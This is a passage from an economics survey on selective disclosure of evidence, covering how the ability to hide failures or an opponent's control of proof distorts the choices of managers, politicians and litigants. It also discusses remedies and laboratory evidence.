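Below x̂, an extra unit of result adds α + (1 − α)q2 to her payoff, because the challenger would publish the result. Above x̂, it adds only α, because he would hide the result. Her payoff is now concave, so she avoids risk.

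The average of min(x, x̂) is x̂ minus the policy's average shortfall below x̂. This shortfall is the manager's average loss when the challenger has proof, whereas it was the value of her option to stay silent when she had proof herself.

Ben-Porath and colleagues' third theorem assumes that only the challenger can hold evidence, q2 is positive, α is below 1, and all projects share the same lowest and highest results. If F is strongly riskier than G, the agent doesn't choose F in any equilibrium. The proof is the same as for the first theorem, except that F's larger shortfall now counts against choosing F. The agent will again give up some expected value, this time to avoid risk.

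Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls, are in a similar position to the challenger. *The Effects of Short-Selling Threats on Incentive Contracts* (De Angelis, Grullon and Michenaud, 2017) found that firms gave managers relatively more stock options after limits on short selling were lifted. Options let managers gain when the share price rises and limit their losses when it falls, so they could offset this kind of caution. But the firms also adopted new takeover defences, and the change in pay does not show that their managers had been turning down good projects.

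### Successes that nobody will reveal

The leader can lose much more when a challenger controls the evidence than when she controls it herself. In the first example, if voters expected the cautious policy, she would stay with it even if the bold one were worth 0 or 8,000, because the challenger would hide the 8,000 and she could not prove it herself. A manager who controls the evidence can at least switch to a better project and sometimes show that it worked.

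The fourth theorem gives the worst-case ratio:

R = α/[α + (1 − α)q2].

With α = 0.25 and q2 = 0.5, this is 0.25/0.625, or 0.4. If only the agent held evidence, the guarantee at the same values would be 77% of the first best.

A short argument gives the bound. Let U be the leader's equilibrium payoff, which equals voters' average belief. The challenger publishes only results that are no higher than x̂, so the average belief cannot exceed x̂, and x̂ is at least U. Now suppose she switched to the first-best policy, G. Even if voters believed 0 whenever the challenger had proof, she would get αE_G(x) + (1 − α)(1 − q2)x̂. In equilibrium she cannot gain by switching, so

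U ≥ αE_G(x) + (1 − α)(1 − q2)U,

and rearranging gives U ≥ R × E_G(x).

The loss comes close to this limit when the better policy rarely succeeds. Suppose the cautious policy is always worth 1, and the bold one is worth 248 one time in a hundred and otherwise nothing, for an average of 2.48. With α = 0.25 and q2 = 0.5, a leader whom voters expect to be cautious would earn 0.999 by switching to the bold policy, slightly less than the 1 she earns now. She therefore stays cautious and gets 40% of the first best.

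This worst case gets steadily worse as the challenger has more evidence. For α = 0.25, R falls from 0.77 when q2 is 0.1 to 0.27 when q2 is 0.9. If the leader has no stake in the true result, R is 0 whenever only the challenger can hold evidence.

### A challenger who always has proof

Ben-Porath and colleagues show that a leader may not choose the best project even when the challenger always has proof and voters therefore know that he is holding something back if he is silent. By contrast, when the manager always had proof, unraveling led her to choose the best project.

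With α = 0 and q2 = 1, a leader might have to choose between a policy worth 10 for certain and one worth 0 or 100 with equal chance. If voters expect her to choose the certain 10, they believe her policy is worth 10 when the challenger says nothing, because no other result seems possible. If she secretly gambled and got 0, the challenger would publish the result. If she got 100, he would keep quiet and voters would still believe 10. Gambling would earn her 5 on average, so she takes the certain 10 and gives up a policy worth 50 on average.

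Unraveling works only for the policy that voters expect. If they expected the gamble, they would take the challenger's silence as proof of 100, because he would have published a 0. She would then earn 50 from the gamble but only 10 from the certain policy, because he would publish the 10. The efficient choice is therefore also an equilibrium. This holds for any set of policies if the challenger always has proof. Voters then take silence to mean the best result that the expected policy can produce, and no other policy can earn her more than its own average.

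The bad equilibrium disappears if every policy has the same possible results. Suppose the safe policy is worth 10 in 99.8% of cases, 0 in 0.1% and 100 in 0.1%, while the gamble also gives a 10 in 0.2% of cases. Voters who know that the challenger has proof now take the challenger's silence to mean that the result was 100, whichever policy they expect the leader to choose. A leader who gambles and succeeds therefore gets full credit, so she picks the gamble in every equilibrium.

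That remedy fails if the challenger lacks proof just 1% of the time. Voters who expect the safe policy then put the value of silence at about 18, because the challenger may have nothing to show. The leader would earn about 9.2 by gambling and 10.1 by playing safe, so the bad equilibrium returns.

Even a small chance that the leader can prove her own result is more reliable. In the original example, with a certain 10, a leader who could prove her result with probability q1 would earn 5 + 45q1 by gambling, so she would leave the safe policy once q1 exceeded 1/9. When both sides always have proof, she can publish the 100 herself. *A Case for Competition in Information Provision* (2026) proves a related result for facts that nobody can change. If two opposed parties both know the truth and can prove it for free, the decision-maker acts correctly in every equilibrium, because the party that benefits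 from the truth will reveal it.

### When both sides can publish

Now suppose the leader obtains proof with probability q1 and the challenger with probability q2. The leader publishes results above x̂ and the challenger publishes results below it, so a good result becomes public with probability q1 and a bad one with probability q2.

If q1 and q2 are equal, good and bad results are equally likely to come out. The same was true when the law made managers publish whatever evidence they obtained, so the manager's expected payoff has the same form. Only E(x) depends on her choice, and she picks the first-best policy as long as α or the common probability is positive. It does not matter whether the two sides tend to obtain proof together or separately, because the argument uses only each side's own probability of obtaining it.

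Ben-Porath and colleagues' fifth theorem covers unequal access by turning the game with two sources into a game with one. If q1 is larger than q2, every result comes out with probability at least q2. That part of the leader's payoff depends on the true result, so it works like a higher outcome weight. In the remaining cases, only good results can come out. Her choices are the same as in a game without a challenger in which

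outcome weight = α + (1 − α)q2, and evidence probability = (q1 − q2)/(1 − q2).

If q2 is larger than q1, she chooses as if only the challenger could have evidence, with probability (q2 − q1)/(1 − q1), and as if the weight on the outcome were α + (1 − α)q1.

When α = 0, q1 = 0.6 and q2 = 0.2, the equivalent game has an outcome weight of 0.2 and an evidence probability of 0.5, so R is 0.6/0.8 = 0.75, compared with about 0.71 without the challenger. The gain can be larger for particular projects. An agent with these chances, choosing between the certain 4 and the gamble on 0 or 6, earns 3.20 on average without a challenger and 3.60 with one.

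The table keeps α at 0 and q1 at 0.6 and raises the challenger's chance of having proof.

| Challenger's chance q2 | Worst-case ratio R | Direction of the distortion |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.71 | Too much risk |
| 0.2 | 0.75 | Too much risk |
| 0.4 | 0.82 | Too much risk |
| 0.6 | 1.00 | None |
| 0.8 | 0.75 | Too much caution |
| 1.0 | 0.60 | Too much caution |

The guarantee improves as the challenger becomes better informed, until he is as well informed as the leader. It weakens if he becomes better informed than she is, and in the worst case a challenger who always has proof leaves her with less than she would be guaranteed without a challenger.

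### How much equal access depends on

Ben-Porath and colleagues think equal access may be the best available remedy in elections, where nobody can write a contract with the candidates. They suggest that a free press can help maintain it. But the result depends on several assumptions that elections may not meet.

The leader and the challenger must have equal access to proof on each policy, not just on average. Suppose one policy is worth 0 or 6, and the leader can prove its result 20% of the time and the challenger 80%. Another is worth 0 or 4, with those chances reversed. Averaged over the two policies, each side has proof half the time. A leader who cares only about what voters believe still always picks the second policy, because she can usually prove its successes and the challenger can seldom prove its failures. She earns 2 on average instead of 3. If both sides had the same chance of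 proof on each policy, that chance could differ between policies without harm, at least for a leader with some stake in the true result.

The second party must also have interests that conflict with the first's and be able to publish alone. An ally who obtained proof would hide the same failures as the leader, and would only raise the leader's chance of having something good to show. *Disclosure and Incentives in Teams* (Onuchic and Ramos, 2023) studies colleagues whose interests partly differ, as when a clever but badly packaged product makes the engineers look good and the marketers look bad. All results come out if any member can publish them, but some stay hidden if everyone must agree, because outsiders cannot tell who blocked them and so do not fully blame anyone.

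The team members also choose how hard to work, and the best disclosure rule depends on whose results their effort improves. Letting any member publish gives the strongest incentives when effort mainly improves a member's own results, but requiring agreement can work better when it mainly improves colleagues' results. Under that rule, an engineer has a reason to help the marketers, because if they look bad, they will veto the release of a product that makes her look good.

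When evidence is unreliable, voters again discount a surprising signal, and they ignore it if they are certain what the policy is worth. Equal access ensures that good and bad signals are disclosed equally often, but voters' beliefs no longer follow the true result one for one, so the policy that impresses them most may not be the best one.

In *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs*, Kartik, Lee and Suen (2026) give each party its own imperfect evidence about a fixed fact. When publishing is free, each party discloses exactly as it would if it were alone. When publishing is costly, each discloses less if the other discloses more. This is because a party that stays silent to avoid the cost knows that the observer will think too badly of its case, and it expects the other party's evidence to correct some of that error. Adding a second party can therefore leave the observer worse informed, even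 if the two are opponents. If hiding evidence costs money instead, for example because of fines, each party discloses more when the other does.

In the leader's case, if publishing had a cost, neither side would publish results close to what voters already believe. The chance that a result was published would then depend on the result, so the argument for equal access would no longer hold.

Equal access to evidence also differs from equal time to present it. Cao and Sun (2026), in *Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention*, consider an audience that averages whatever it sees without allowing for selection. A fifth of all findings are 9s and the rest are 4s, so the true average is 5. One advocate shows only 9s and the other only 4s. If each fills half of the time, the audience estimates the average at 6.5. If each finding instead has a fixed slot that stays empty when its owner withholds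 it, the first advocate fills a fifth of her slots and the second fills four fifths. The audience then sees the right mix and estimates 5. Giving the advocates equal numbers of slots works here only because both draw on the same mix of findings.

### Courts and unequal evidence

The two sides in a court case rarely have equal access to evidence. For example, a doctor decides in private how much care to take, and a harmed patient may sue. Courts in common-law countries usually decide such cases on the preponderance of evidence, so the patient wins if negligence is more likely than not. Demougin and Fluet's *Preponderance of Evidence* shows that this standard gives the doctor the strongest available incentive to take care, even if one side has better access to evidence and both sides distort it.

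Even the strongest available incentive can be too weak. Suppose a doctor's carelessness causes a loss of 100, and the evidence points to negligence 80% of the time if she was careless and 30% if she was careful. Her expected damages are 80 if she is careless and 30 if she is careful, so she takes care only if it costs her less than 50, even though it would prevent a loss of 100.

Demougin and Fluet (2007) point out in *Rules of Proof, Courts, and Incentives* that the standard may also allow a bad equilibrium. Suppose both sides have a basic file, and each may have further evidence. If the court would find for the patient on the basic file alone, a doctor with helpful evidence will produce it, so one who produces nothing looks negligent. If the court would find for the doctor, the patient does not sue. A doctor who did face such a suit would have no reason to pay to produce more evidence,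 so the court could infer little from her silence. The court interprets silence correctly in both cases, but one interpretation may lead doctors to take less care.

As with the certain 10 and the gamble, the outcome depends on what people already take silence to mean. Unlike voters, courts have a remedy, because the law can put the burden of proof on the doctor when that leads to more care. A judge can achieve the same effect by announcing during the trial how she will rule if she hears nothing more.

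### Opponents who choose their own part

So far the challenger's chance of having proof has been fixed, but real opponents decide how hard to look for it. If searching were free, the leader and the challenger would both search until they were sure of having proof, so they would have equal access to it. When searching takes money or effort, the observer's rules affect how much evidence the two sides find. *Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination* (Fluet and Lanzi, 2026) models a trial in which both sides spend resources on searching and then choose what to show. Letting a defendant cross-examine the plaintiff exposes some concealment but also makes some honest testimony look dishonest. For given evidence, the overall risk of a wrong verdict stays the same, but part of it shifts from one side to the other. The plaintiff, now less likely to win, searches less, so verdicts become less accurate.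 If the plaintiff's own lawyer can question the witness again afterwards, the court makes fewer errors with the evidence it has, though the plaintiff still has less reason to search.

*Challenger entry and electoral accountability* (Morrier, 2025) finds that letting a potential challenger decide whether to run can reduce or worsen an incumbent's policy distortions. *Electoral competition, control and learning* (Dewan and Hortala-Vallve, 2017) finds that an opponent's campaign may leave voters worse off overall if it reveals little about the opponent's ability but still changes which policy the incumbent picks.

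## Whether mandatory disclosure, commitment or pay can correct the choice

An opponent with equal access to evidence can correct a leader's choice, but most managers have no such opponent. In the basic model, the manager also chooses the first-best project if a law makes her publish whatever she can prove, if she publicly promises to obtain proof, or if her pay depends only on the final result. Each of these measures is harder to arrange in practice than in the model.

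### A duty to publish everything

In the original example, requiring the manager to publish a 0 as well as a 6 removes her reason to gamble on F. But someone has to find out what proof she has, because outsiders can't tell whether she is hiding proof or has none.

An inspector can remove the incentive to switch from G to F without finding every hidden result. Suppose the decision-maker cares only about what investors believe, and they expect her to choose G. Suppose the inspector uncovers and publishes half of all hidden results. If she switches to F, she gains 2 whenever she can prove a 6. When she has proof of a 0 and hides it, she loses 4 half the time, or 2 on average. The gain and loss cancel, so she has no reason to switch, however often she obtains proof. With a fine of 4 for each exposed result, the inspector would need to find only a quarter of hidden results.

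Long shots are harder to deter. If F paid 60 one time in twenty, it would still average 3, but the inspector would have to find about 74% of hidden results. She would have many more failures to hide, but each success would gain her 56 instead of 2.

### A public promise to obtain proof

If investors can see what an agent does to obtain evidence, and obtaining it costs the agent nothing, Ben-Porath and colleagues expect the agent to commit to obtaining proof with certainty. No law then has to force disclosure, because unraveling leads the agent to disclose anyway. If q = 1/2 and the manager has no stake in the true result, she earns 3 without this commitment and 4 with it, so she would pay up to 1 to make it credible, perhaps by hiring an independent laboratory to run a trial by a fixed date.

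A promise to raise the chance of proof can be worse than no promise if it doesn't go far enough. With an outcome weight of 0.2, a manager who raises her chance of proof from a quarter to a half starts to gamble, and her payoff falls from 4 to 3.60. The promise must also cover every project, but nobody can promise early proof for a project that pays a certain 10 many years from now. A promise to test its rival more thoroughly makes silence look worse.

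An agent can also promise to publish every test it runs. Migrow and Severinov compare this promise with an observer's promise to approve a project after a fixed number of successful tests. In their model, the agent divides a budget between improving the project and testing it. The table applies their formulas to a budget of ten units and a project that costs 0.7.

| Who commits | Units spent on improvement | Tests | Successes needed | Average return | Chance of approval |
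|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 3 | 7 | 5 | 0.80 | 79% |
| The observer, to an approval rule | 5 | 5 | 1 | 0.86 | 99.8% |
| The agent, to publishing every test | 7 | 3 | 1 | 0.89 | 99.4% |

An observer who sees only three tests knows that the agent had seven units left for improvement. The observer still asks for one success, because the agent could have left those units unused to save itself the effort. This arrangement works only if the agent cannot run extra tests in secret, so someone has to count the tests.

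The observer's promise is harder to keep. After one success in five tests, the project's expected return is 0.58, less than its cost, so the observer would rather reject it. Adding this promise to the agent's would also do harm, since the agent limits its tests only because the observer would respond to extra ones by asking for more successes. In the version published in 2022, Migrow and Severinov find that the agent divides the budget the same way whether it decides at the start or step by step, so letting it learn as it goes would not solve the problem.

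### Pay for the final result

A manager paid only on the project's final earnings would choose G, and when q = 1/2, even a weight of 1/3 on the outcome is enough. But Ben-Porath and colleagues give two reasons why firms find it hard to stop rewarding a high current share price.

One difficulty with paying the manager on the final result is that it may take years to arrive, and she needs an income in the meantime. Limited liability makes it hard to recover that income if the project fails. Suppose the firm pays her 10% of today's share price and later tops this up to 10% of the final result, but cannot reclaim anything. If investors expect G, they value a silent firm at 4, and G earns her 0.4. F earns her 0.6 if it succeeds, and if it fails she keeps the 0.4 she has already been paid, so she averages 0.5. She would choose F even if she never obtained proof, because she earns as much from a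 failed F as from G.

The other reason is that shareholders may want to change the contract. Suppose it promises her 10% of the final result and nothing for the share price. Switching from G to F then costs her 0.1 on average. But if she later has proof of a 6, shareholders who are about to sell would gain 2 per firm if she published it, and they would be willing to pay her to do so. Suppose she expects a quarter of their gain, or 0.5. When q = 1/2, F brings her this payment in a quarter of cases, which is worth 0.125 on average. That is more than the 0.1 she loses by switching, so she chooses F. The shareholders would be better off if they could commit to never making such an offer.

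A firm could instead write a contract that pays for evidence. *Brave New Data* (2026) studies an expert who searches for hard evidence and can withhold it but not fake it. The employer loses nothing by considering only contracts under which the expert discloses everything, and such a contract must never pay the expert less for disclosing a finding than for disclosing nothing. An employer can meet this condition by paying for documented failures, but investors cannot, because they will not pay more for a firm with a verified result of 0 than for one that discloses nothing.

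The timing of pay also affects disclosure. In *Contracting for Experimentation with Private Findings* (2026), an agent conceals a finding as long as the expected later bonus is worth more than the pay for reporting now. For example, if reporting today earns 5, and waiting offers a 70% chance of earning 8 and otherwise nothing, the agent gains 0.6 on average by waiting.

In *A Theory of Dynamic Mechanism Design with Endogenous Information and Hidden Actions*, Tian (2026) shows that a suitable menu of fees can induce both truthful reports and the hidden work of producing evidence. Under such a contract, the best policy may be to disclose all, some or none of the evidence, depending on its value and cost. Tian also finds that pay and disclosure generally have to be designed together, which is difficult when a legislature sets one and a company board sets the other.

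### A duty that covers only some results

Disclosure laws rarely cover everything a manager knows. *Mandatory vs. Voluntary ESG Disclosure, Efficiency, and Real Effects* (Aghamolla and An, 2021) studies laws on environmental, social and governance (ESG) reporting. A manager privately chooses between a traditional project and a cleaner one that is likely to earn less. She may later learn the project's cash flow and ESG quality. The law requires her to publish what she learns about ESG quality, but she can hide poor cash flow. Some shareholders care only about money, while others also care about ESG quality, and she wants to weight each group's interests by its size.

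Aghamolla and An find that the law leads her to choose the clean project too often, even when shareholders as a whole would prefer the traditional one. We can see why in a simplified version with invented figures. High cash flow is worth 10 to shareholders and a good environmental result 5, averaged over both kinds of shareholder.

| | Traditional project | Clean project |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of high cash flow | 0.8 | 0.5 |
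| Chance of a good environmental result | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Average value | 9.0 | 8.5 |

Suppose the manager cares only about investors' beliefs and has an independent one-in-two chance of obtaining proof of each result. If investors expect the traditional project, they value cash flow at 6.67 when she says nothing about it. If she switched to the clean project, she would lose only 0.5 on cash flow on average, because investors would still use that value whenever she stayed silent. She would gain 1.25 on the environment, where good and bad results become public equally often. If investors expect the clean project, switching back would gain her 1.0 on cash flow but lose her 1.25 on the environment. She therefore always picks the clean project, and shareholders lose 0.5.

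If she could hide poor environmental results as well as poor cash flow, she would pick the clean project about 61% of the time, and shareholders would lose only 0.3. If the law required her to disclose both, she would pick the traditional project. The harm comes from requiring her to disclose poor environmental results while letting her hide poor cash flow.

The comparison changes when more shareholders care about the environment. If a good environmental result is worth 8, the clean project is the better one, and under the law she always chooses it. Without the law, she would pick the traditional project about one time in twenty. This agrees with Aghamolla and An's general result, which they summarize on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, that voluntary disclosure is more efficient when few shareholders have social concerns and the mandate is more efficient when many do.

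Aghamolla and An count only shareholders when they measure efficiency. A government that wants to cut pollution may welcome what they call overinvestment, because people who own no shares also benefit from cleaner air. They find that the mandate increases sustainable investment, and they cite recent studies in which firms' emissions fell after such laws took effect.

### Rejected projects on the record

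A duty to publish everything might also cover projects that the manager considered and turned down. *Scrutiny and Conservatism* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) examines what happens if others later judge her against the best of these. In the paper, the manager wants exactly what her investor wants, but she expects criticism for turning down any project that looks good in hindsight.

In their example, the manager chooses between a familiar project that pays 4 in any market and a novel one that pays 8 in a favourable market and 0 in an unfavourable one. The two markets are equally likely. Before choosing, the manager receives a private signal that puts the chance of a favourable market at either 3/4 or 1/4. She picks the novel project after the good signal and the familiar one after the bad signal. This earns 5 on average, compared with 4 if she never considers the novel project.

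Each signal is misleading a quarter of the time, and when it is, she ends up 4 short of the best project on record, so her average shortfall is 1. If criticism lowers her payoff by K for each unit of shortfall, her expected payoff from considering both projects is 5 − K. When K is above 1, she does better by never developing the novel idea.

Suppose instead that she can keep the novel project off the record unless she carries it out. Nobody can then hold it against her if she turns it down, so her average shortfall falls to a half, and considering both projects is worth 5 − K/2. For any K between 1 and 2, she explores the novel idea if she may do so confidentially, but not if she must record it. A duty to record rejected projects then produces no extra information, because she never explores the novel project and so has no rejection to record.

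This effect requires harsh judges. At K = 1, the manager minds missing a unit of return as much as she values earning one. The judges must also ignore what she knew when she decided, whereas the investors in the basic model interpret all evidence correctly. A record of her signal that others could check would help, but private judgement often leaves none. Confidentiality does not help when she carries out a novel project that fails. Cheung and Wang therefore treat confidentiality as an addition to tolerance of failure, not a replacement, and they allow that the benefits of a full record may outweigh the harm. A firm might keep some of those benefits by reporting how many ideas it rejected without listing each one.

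### When the chance to prove success is the reason to work

All these remedies treat the manager's wish to show good results as a problem. But so far, choosing among projects has taken no effort or money from her. If good work requires either and nobody can see her doing it, the prospect of proving success may be her main reason to do it. In the model in *CSR disclosure* (2025), for example, firms invest nothing in social responsibility if they disclose nothing about it, but they invest efficiently if they disclose exactly how much they spend.

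Suppose, again with invented figures, that a line pays 6 with probability 1/4 and otherwise nothing. The manager can raise that probability to 3/4 by doing work that costs her 1. The work adds 3 to the average result. If no proof can come out, her outcome weight of 0.2 means she gains only 0.6 from the work, so she does not do it.

Suppose she can privately commission a study for 0.2, which gives her proof of the result half the time. If she may publish or hide that proof, then in the only equilibrium she works and commissions the study. Investors value a firm that publishes no proof at 3.6, and she earns 3.3 after her costs. She would earn 3.18 if she secretly neither worked nor commissioned the study.

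If proof arrived half the time at no cost, a duty to publish would motivate her even more. She would gain 1.8 from working, compared with 1.08 if she could hide failures, because failures would hurt her as well. But a duty also reduces what she gains from paying for a study. If investors expect her to work, they value a silent firm at 4.5. A study would prove the firm worth 6 in some cases and 0 in others, which also averages 4.5, so she would not pay the 0.2 for it. Without the study, she has too little reason to work.

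She does not give up entirely, because if investors expected no work, she could surprise them by working and proving it. She does both two thirds of the time and neither the rest. The average result falls from 4.5 to 3.5, and she earns 2.7.

*Dynamic Information Acquisition and Optimal Disclosure Frequency* (Lee and Marinovic, 2023) studies the same conflict over time. A manager first makes a hidden investment that raises the chance that her firm is of high quality. News about its quality then reaches her at a random moment, and she can pay to make it arrive sooner. She publishes good news at once and hides bad news for as long as she can.

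Investors grow more suspicious the longer a firm's manager is silent. Suppose they start out 85% confident that quality is high. If news arrives at a rate of 0.1 a year, ten years of silence lower their confidence to 68%. If they think she is paying to raise the rate to 0.35, the same ten years lower it to 15%. She waits at first, then starts paying for information once the share price has fallen far enough below what she thinks the firm is worth.

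The better she is at obtaining information, the more she invests, because she is more likely to be able to prove that the investment worked. But much of her spending on information is wasteful. As with a seller's costly tests, she would spend nothing on information if investors could see how much she spent.

Lee and Marinovic then add regular dates on which the manager must reveal anything she has learned. If she has learned nothing by then, investors find this out, and the share price returns to its starting level. She therefore stops paying for information shortly before each date. This saves money but reduces her chances of proving success. Lee and Marinovic recommend less frequent reports if the aim is to encourage investment, and more frequent ones if it is to cut wasteful spending on information.

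The draft's model shows that compulsory reports can lower investment, but the draft is inconsistent about when this happens. In a formal result, for some values of the other parameters, reports raise investment when it is cheap and lower it when it is costly. According to the introduction, however, reports raise investment when it is costly. The model therefore gives good reason to expect that a reporting duty can discourage hidden work, but it is a poor guide to which firms are at risk.

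### Innovation that rivals can copy

A duty to publish has another effect when competitors can learn from the results. Lucas Mahieux describes a model of this in *The Impact of Financial Disclosure on Firm Innovation* on the CLS Blue Sky Blog (2025). In each of two periods, two firms choose between an old production method and a new one. Nobody knows how likely the new method is to succeed, but its chances are the same at both firms, so each can learn from the other's first attempt.

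If managers care only about long-run profits, compulsory disclosure leads to too little innovation, because each firm would rather let the other take the risk. Without disclosure, firms may innovate too much, because neither learns from the other. Compulsory disclosure is still more efficient than no disclosure.

Mahieux finds that voluntary disclosure becomes more efficient than a mandate when managers also care about today's share price. Being able to hide a failure makes these managers more willing to try the new method, and rivals learn just as much as under a mandate because managers always publish successes. The freedom to hide a 0 led the manager in the founding example to take a bad gamble, but here it helps offset managers' reluctance to try a worthwhile method.

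*Reporting Regulation and Corporate Innovation* (Breuer, Leuz and Vanhaverbeke, 2025) provides some evidence on the effects of a mandate by comparing firms on either side of the size thresholds in European reporting rules. Forcing firms to publish financial statements reduced the number of innovating firms and the average firm's spending on innovation. Total spending in each industry did not fall, so the mandate seems mainly to have changed which firms innovate. Smaller firms lost most, while other firms, especially larger ones, benefited from the published information.

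### Work, proof and gambles

Whether a manager should be free to hide bad results depends on what else she could do with that freedom. Suppose working costs the manager 1 and commissioning a study costs her 0.2, and she can also choose a long shot that takes no work and succeeds one time in twenty. The table shows how often she works and what she earns after costs.

| Long shot available | Works if disclosure is voluntary | Works under a duty | Payoff if voluntary | Payoff under a duty |
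|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 67% | 3.30 | 2.70 |
| Pays 30, average 1.5 | 81% | 67% | 2.93 | 2.70 |
| Pays 40, average 2 | 40% | 46% | 2.39 | 2.60 |

When no long shot is available, voluntary disclosure is clearly better than mandatory disclosure. It is still better when the long shot is worth no more than doing nothing, even though the long shot then tempts her away from work about a fifth of the time. Once the long shot averages 2, mandatory disclosure is better because it stops her from hiding the long shot's many failures.

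The cost of proof matters as much as the gamble. If proof were free and arrived half the time, a duty to publish would lead her to work in all three cases. Such a duty therefore suits results that firms already record, such as sales or accidents, better than results that someone must pay to discover. Getting proof must also not use up resources that the work needs, whereas the agent's tests in Migrow and Severinov's model do.

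Whether she needs the prospect of disclosure depends on her own stake in the true result. If her outcome weight is above 0.4, she would do the work in all three cases even if no proof could become public, so the freedom to publish only her successes could worsen her choice but not improve it.

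## Evidence from laboratories, firms and public services

The models predict that people take worse gambles when they can hide the failures. To test this directly, an experimenter would let participants choose a project in private and later decide whether to show proof of its result. She would then compare their project choices with those of participants who cannot withhold proof.

An experiment could offer participants a choice between project G, which is worth 4 for certain, and project F, which is equally likely to be worth 0 or 6. A computer would produce proof of a project's value half the time, and participants would earn whatever an observer guesses their project is worth. If participants may withhold proof, in theory they should all choose F. If the computer shows the observer every proof it produces, they should all choose G. Some participants may enjoy gambling, but they would lean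 towards F under either rule, so the difference between the two groups would still show the effect of being able to hide a 0.

None of the experiments described below isolates this effect, although several come close. Du and Shahriar (2024), in *Information disclosure in mitigating moral hazard*, study a worker deciding whether to take on a task of unknown difficulty. In theory, an employer who delays revealing the difficulty can keep the worker going even when the task turns out to be hard. In the laboratory, delay worked better than immediate disclosure or none, but only when the employer could not disclose immediately. The employer controls the information and nobody chooses the task's difficulty, so the worker never picks a project in order to have results to show.

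Kirchsteiger, Lenaerts and Suchon (2022), in *Does voluntary information disclosure lead to less cooperation than mandatory disclosure?*, compare voluntary with mandatory disclosure in a sequential prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player can gain by letting the other down. Kamei (2019), in *Voluntary Disclosure of Information and Cooperation in Simultaneous-Move Economic Interactions*, lets players reveal their past behaviour before they contribute to a common pot. Both experiments are about cooperation, and neither offers a choice between a safe project and a risky one.

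In *An experimental investigation of persuasion through selective disclosure of evidence* (Degan, Li and Xie, 2023), a persuader selects evidence to win approval for a project, and some decision-makers face a robot instead of a human. But the persuader does not choose which project to propose.

### How people read silence

Experimenters know much more about what observers conclude when they see no evidence, which is the other half of the theory. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) had senders decide whether to reveal private information to receivers (*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*). Senders revealed good news and withheld bad news. How much they withheld depended on how they expected receivers to respond, and on average they predicted this correctly. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback.

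Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2026), in *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, measured the size of such errors with 414 students in New York. An urn was equally likely to be red or yellow. A sender who knew the colour drew balls marked A, B, C or D from it. In the red urn, 45% of the balls were As and 10% Ds, and in the yellow urn these shares were reversed. The sender could show some of the balls drawn to a receiver, who then stated the percentage chance that the urn was red. The sender earned more the higher this number was, while the receiver earned more for being accurate. Each student played 30 rounds, and the results come from the last 15.

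In the simplest version, the sender draws one ball and either shows it or hides it. Under the unraveling argument, senders should hide nothing better than a D and so show at least 78% of the balls they draw, but they showed 66%. Receivers who saw no ball guessed about 10 percentage points too high, given what senders were actually hiding, and receivers who saw a ball guessed about 5 points too high. When senders had three balls and could show them all, receivers who saw none guessed about 15 points too high, and those who saw all three made no significant error on average.

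In other versions, the sender drew 10 or 50 balls but could show only one or three. Senders could usually find good balls to show, so they had little reason to hide anything. Receivers partly allowed for this. After seeing a single A, they put the chance of a red urn at 82% if the sender had drawn one ball and at 64% if the sender had drawn 50. The second guess was still too high, because a yellow urn yields at least one A in 50 draws more than 99% of the time, so seeing an A is almost no evidence of a red urn. Farina and colleagues estimate from regressions that the best guess was about 55%, which is above 50% only because some senders chose not to show an A from a yellow urn.

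Receivers made errors of similar size whether senders hid evidence or selected it. Selection misled them more overall, because senders selected in nearly every round but hid evidence in only about a third of the rounds in which they could have shown everything.

Caution, rather than trust, might explain the errors about silence, but it cannot explain the errors about selection. Receivers' guesses generally moved too little with the evidence, and someone who always stays close to 50% will overestimate a silent sender, whose urn is probably yellow. But when receivers saw an A chosen from 50 balls, they moved further from 50% than they should have. Farina and colleagues suggest that some receivers take whatever they see at face value and conclude nothing from what they do not see, which is consistent with both kinds of error.

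The disclosure models do not allow for a minority of senders who showed their best balls when the urn was red but held them back when it was yellow, apparently because they did not want to mislead the receiver. They made up 18% of senders in the one-ball version and 17% when senders could show three balls out of 50, where they averaged 51 points a round, compared with 65 for senders who always showed their best balls. People like this might also be reluctant to pick F in the hope of hiding a 0, but the experiment could not test this because senders had no say over the urn.

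These senders' honesty also weakens the case for compulsory disclosure. When an honest sender hides an A, the receiver gets a useful hint that the urn is yellow, and a rule requiring senders to show every ball would remove that hint. Farina and colleagues simulated this rule for the one-ball version. The correlation between the urn's colour and the receiver's guess stayed at 0.32, and rose to 0.34 if they also assumed that receivers would interpret each ball correctly on average.

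In *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning*, senders revealed more bad news when they had two attributes to disclose instead of one. They expected receivers to be especially suspicious of someone who disclosed only one of the two, but receivers were no more suspicious than when there was a single attribute to disclose. These senders overestimated the penalty for silence, while those studied by Jin and colleagues judged it correctly, so we cannot assume that an agent always knows how large the penalty will be.

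### When the observer trusts silence

The theory so far has assumed that investors discount silence correctly. Suppose instead that they always value a silent firm at 4, whatever the manager is likely to be hiding. If she has no stake in the true result, she still chooses F. Investors then value her firm at 4 + q on average (4.5 when q = 1/2), as they did when she secretly switched from G to F.

F is worth only 3 on average. When investors discounted silence correctly, the manager lost by choosing F, because she earned 3 instead of the 4 she would have earned from G. Now she earns 4.5, and the investors who pay that price lose 1.5.

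What a manager wants from disclosure rules depends on how carefully her investors think. With careful investors, she would have given up as much as 1 unit of her payoff for a credible way to promise proof. The same promise would lower her payoff from 4.5 to 4 if investors were trusting, so she would have reason to resist it.

More frequent proof also stops helping when investors are trusting. Careful investors grow more suspicious of silence as q rises, so the manager chooses F less often. Trusting investors don't grow more suspicious, so a higher q only gives her more chances to show a 6. The table compares the two cases for a manager who cares only about what investors believe.

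| Evidence probability q | True value, careful investors | True value, trusting investors | Average valuation by trusting investors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 4.10 |
| 0.50 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 4.50 |
| 0.75 | 3.50 | 3.00 | 4.75 |
| 0.90 | 3.80 | 3.00 | 4.90 |

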